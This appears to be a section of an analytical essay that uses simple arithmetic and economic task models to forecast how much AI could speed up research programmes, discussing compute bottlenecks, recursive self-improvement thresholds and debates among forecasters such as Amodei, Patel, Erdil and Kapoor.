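The best evidence of how the problem would have gone without AI is the work Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did by hand. Their method produced breakdowns only under rough forces, and for related equations. The rule of thumb used for HAWK, counting from the prize announcement in 2000, gives even odds that a proof would have taken at least 26 more years. That estimate is probably too long, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method was recent and had brought the problem closer to a solution. But Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on it for most of a year with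 earlier AI models and made slow progress, so without any AI the proof would probably have taken years longer.

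## What do past cases imply for forecasts of AI-driven research?

Forecasting how much time AI will save a research programme uses the same arithmetic as estimating how much time a past tool saved, but the forecaster has to guess the finish dates both with and without AI. For a past tool, one of those dates is on record.

Suppose a programme would take 10 years without AI: 4 years of analysis, then 4 of experiments, then 2 of trials that a regulator requires. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the programme takes 0.4 + 4 + 2 = 6.4 years. If AI also doubles the speed of the experiments, the programme takes 0.4 + 2 + 2 = 4.4 years. The table starts from the 4.4-year forecast and changes one assumption at a time.

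| Change | Length of programme |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years |
| Analysis is 100 times faster instead of 10 | 4.0 years |
| Experiments are no faster | 6.4 years |
| Experiments are 4 times faster instead of 2 | 3.4 years |
| Trials take 1 year instead of 2 | 3.4 years |
| Without AI, analysis takes 2 years and experiments 6 | 5.2 years |
| Without AI, analysis takes 6 years and experiments 2 | 3.6 years |

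Once the analysis is ten times faster, another tenfold gain saves only about four months. The estimate of time saved changes by two years depending on whether AI speeds up the experiments at all. Most tests of AI measure its skill at well-defined tasks like the analysis, so forecasters know less about its effect on the experiments, even though that has a larger effect on the estimate.

A tool can also save time by preventing failures. Suppose half of all programmes fail their trials and have to start again. Without AI, the average time to a success is 10/0.5 = 20 years. Making the analysis ten times faster cuts this to 6.4/0.5 = 12.8 years. A tool that made no step faster but raised the success rate to 80% would cut the 20 years to 10/0.8 = 12.5. A forecast based only on speed would miss that saving.

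The 10-year estimate should account for better tools that would have arrived without AI, just as the Human Genome Project's planners counted on cheaper sequencing when they chose 2005 as the finish date. AI will also improve during the programme. If AI can't speed up the experiments until two years after they begin, the programme takes 0.4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.4 years.

### Tasks that only people can do

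Economists usually model AI in research by dividing the work into many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2017 paper in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode.

In these models the bottleneck is the set of tasks that people still have to do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for how much research people and AI could do together if computing power were unlimited. As a multiple of what the same people could do alone, it is:

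ceiling = 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 in the model.

| Elasticity | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 22 | 464 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

When the elasticity is close to zero, the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. At 0.5, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% raises the ceiling a hundredfold. Two forecasters who agree on nearly everything else can therefore make vastly different forecasts if one expects people to keep a tenth of the tasks and the other expects a hundredth. Sequencing machines and AlphaFold each took over only a few tasks, so their histories offer little help in choosing between the last two columns.

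Research may also stay far below the ceiling. In the same model, total capacity can't exceed the sum of human and AI labour. If a laboratory's AI supplies nine times as much labour as its staff, the laboratory can do at most ten times as much research as the staff could alone, even where the formula gives a ceiling of 100.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses a model of this kind to compare fields, from cancer drugs to software design. The gain in each field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, so the same AI system can have very different effects in different fields. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) attributes the main difference to testing. New drugs and chips need physical tests, whereas AI can write software, test it and try again thousands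 of times on a computer.

### When AI improves AI

AI research is mostly digital too, and its results include AI that is better at doing research. Forecasters often summarise the effect as a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI improves because AI is helping. If people working alone would take 10 years to develop some ability, a multiplier of 2 shortens that to 5 years, and a multiplier of 1.25 shortens it to 8.

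Small early speed-ups matter a lot in forecasts of AI-driven research, even when the forecasters expect much bigger ones later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

How much AI speeds up research is hard to infer from trends in AI's abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of those abilities, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. People could have produced that acceleration with little help from AI, by finding a better way to train models.

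Cunningham and colleagues model the process as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next improvement in algorithms. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. The condition is:

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of algorithms on ability > 1

The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

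Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests.

The effect of ability on research is the least certain of the three. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must make AI research about 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. AI is speeding up research, but on these figures progress would slow if laboratories stopped adding people and chips.

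This conclusion could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research rises to ln(10)/ln(3) = 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. With the lower estimate of 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is 18%.

Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster but algorithms aren't improving faster, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. The 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, and such reports have been too optimistic before. But Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the true figure is rising.

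Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and colleagues have modelled a wider loop, which Cunningham and colleagues also describe. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. This loop can relieve a shortage of computing power, but it takes longer because the chips have to be built.

An acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose a model's training has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part 100 times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of what it was, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than others, which would produce such "growth spurts".

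### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI laboratories could soon have far more AI researchers than they can supply with chips for experiments. How much this shortage would limit research depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gave opposite answers depending on whether researchers need experiments as large as the biggest models. Its two authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, have since joined Cunningham's team, which called the earlier findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper. Nobody seems to have a better estimate, so measurements of this elasticity don't support a confident forecast that limited computing power will or won't stop an acceleration.

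Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models. If AI could choose experiments well enough to skip half of them, it would free a lot of chips. Researchers might also learn more from small experiments, though some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one.

METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had no confidence in the conclusion.

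Some readers of METR's report suspected that Anthropic's progress came more from spending than from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who pointed out that spending on computing power was growing even faster than the models' abilities. METR's finding about computing power doesn't settle the question, because it covered only the compute used for training. A laboratory can also buy chips to run experiments and AI researchers.

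### Decades of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could compress decades of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. The 10-year programme shows what that speedup would require.

Suppose there are five discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and needs a programme like the one above. The next team can start when the previous experiments finish, without waiting for the trials. Without AI, the chain takes 5 × 8 + 2 = 42 years. With analysis ten times faster and experiments twice as fast, it takes 5 × 2.4 + 2 = 14 years. If analysis stays ten times faster, experiments would have to be 3.3 times as fast as they are without AI for the chain to finish in 10 years, and 20 times as fast for it to finish in 5.

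The slower end of Amodei's range is not absurd. Better analysis could make many experiments unnecessary, and laboratories could run others side by side. AI might also help people invent better instruments, and a single instrument can lead to many discoveries, as Lister's microscope lenses did in bacteriology. The faster end looks much harder to reach, because cells and animals take time to grow however well researchers plan the experiment.

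If researchers could learn whether an idea was right only by testing it in patients, each discovery would have to wait for the trials before it. The trials alone would then take 5 × 2 = 10 years, and the whole chain would take 22 years.

Amodei may be a good forecaster of AI itself. In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that models had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. But the forecast for biology also depends on laboratories and hospitals.

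In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that forecasts like Amodei's ignore such constraints. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with two other transformative technologies, electricity and the internet.

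Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery, and that clinical trials would then be the bottleneck. They criticise people who stop there without asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, or how regulators could work differently. In the 10-year programme, halving the time spent on trials saves a year, almost three times as much as raising the analysis speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

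Past cases give a lot of support to the view that organisations' decisions can delay research. Low priority held back the American hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet government at first ignored what its spies told it about the atomic bomb. But organisations can change quickly when they have a reason, as the Human Genome Project may have done in response to competition from Celera. If AI produces a large queue of promising drugs, patients and companies will have a strong reason to press for faster trials.

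The dispute is partly about whether the delays are physically necessary or result from human choices. Regulators can accept smaller trials or hire more reviewers, but they can't find out in six months whether a drug is safe to take for five years. Forecasts would be more useful if they divided the two years of trials into the time needed to observe a drug's effects on the body and the time spent waiting for people to act.

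### Is mathematics a preview?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks AI research could speed up as suddenly as mathematics did. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

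In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Patel accepts that AI has been much better at settling well-defined questions than at finding deep new ones, but argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding and may be disappointed by a proof that teaches them nothing, whereas an AI laboratory mainly wants a better model and will use a method that nobody understands.

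Progress in AI is also fairly easy to measure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, replied that choosing a measure AI can't cheat on and gathering the data to train for it are most of the work.

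Patel bases this answer on an experiment with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial text. This work required only knowledge of machine learning, so Patel thinks AI could do it too. That inference is reasonable for the first stage of training, but weaker for teaching a model medicine or law, where somebody has to know what a good answer looks like.

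The *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, appeared in 2017. Patel also reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already knew about its main ingredient, a technique called *attention*. AI systems trying every combination of known ideas might have found it by 2015.

Patel was summarising an essay that Douglas had not finished. As with the idea that ancient craftsmen could have built a bicycle, we need to check whether the technology of the time was good enough, in this case the chips, software and data of 2015. Even if it was, the example shows only how long one good idea went unnoticed, not how many others remain to be found.

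Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical that better AI alone would be enough. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that the next three years will bring a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself so much on a fixed pool of chips that ten years of progress might take six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

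Ten years of progress in six months is a 20-fold speed-up. If progress is proportional to research capacity, the task formula implies that AI would have to do at least 78% of research tasks at an elasticity of 0.5, and at least 95% at an elasticity close to zero. These minimums assume unlimited computing power. With a fixed pool of chips, AI would have to do more.

In October 2026, AI at Anthropic still advanced research mainly as an assistant and rarely entirely on its own, staff told METR. METR saw some signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more, according to The Indian Express. Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, but expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

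These findings count against Kokotajlo's date more than against the idea itself. Mathematicians could have reported similar failures a year or two before Navier–Stokes. But a rejected paper is harder to fix than a wrong proof, because no computer can check whether a research question was worth asking. Erdil's probability of 10–20% seems to fit the evidence better, though it is still high enough to plan for. Patel was surprised by how much the two agreed on, including that the world needs a plan in either case.

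### Are earlier tools a fair comparison?

Earlier tools are a good guide to how much time AI might save in programmes with long physical steps, but a much worse guide for work that AI can do and check entirely on a computer.

The computer provides the best historical reason for caution. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but aren't 100 million times as productive. American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Jones attributes this to weak links, the tasks that computers didn't improve, and expects weak links to slow any acceleration from AI too.

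Still, nobody expected a 1970s computer to take over the weak links. People decided what to calculate, wrote the program and interpreted the answer. AI now does some of each. If it eventually does nearly all of them, the history of computers will be a poor guide, for the same reason that the ceiling rises so steeply in the last column of the task table. AI's abilities are very uneven, though. Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve a famous problem in mathematics but can't replace a video editor.

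AI can also suggest a different route, which a faster calculator can't do. The hydrogen bomb programme spent years on a design that didn't work, and a new idea probably saved more time than a better computer would have. Where a new route avoids the slowest step, forecasts based on the old list of steps will be too pessimistic. But somebody usually has to test the new route. Co-Scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis that researchers had already spent several years testing.

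Self-improvement in technology isn't entirely new. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, which Hyperdimensional calls "weak recursion". The important question is how strong the feedback loop is. According to the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, industries such as farming and semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. For AI, the estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% suggests that the loop is unusually strong but probably can't yet sustain itself.

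The remaining problems may also get harder. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress required more resources than the last, and concluded that new ideas in the field were probably getting harder to find. The same article summarises the arguments of the writer Ramez Naam, who expects each gain in ability to bring a smaller speed-up than the one before. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the economy as a whole has already gained a great many researchers without a matching rise in growth.

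A tool can remain just as useful for reaching a fixed goal when problems get harder. If a result needs 100 person-years of work, doubling the work done each year halves the wait, however hard the next result will be. But harder problems require laboratories to keep increasing their efforts, which changes how much time a single improvement saves.

If research effort grows at a steady rate and a tool doubles it once, results far in the future arrive sooner by about the time effort would otherwise have taken to double. That is nearly 18 years in a field where effort grows by 4% a year, but less than eight months in AI, where effort has been tripling every year. The tool could save more time if it also makes the next tool better.
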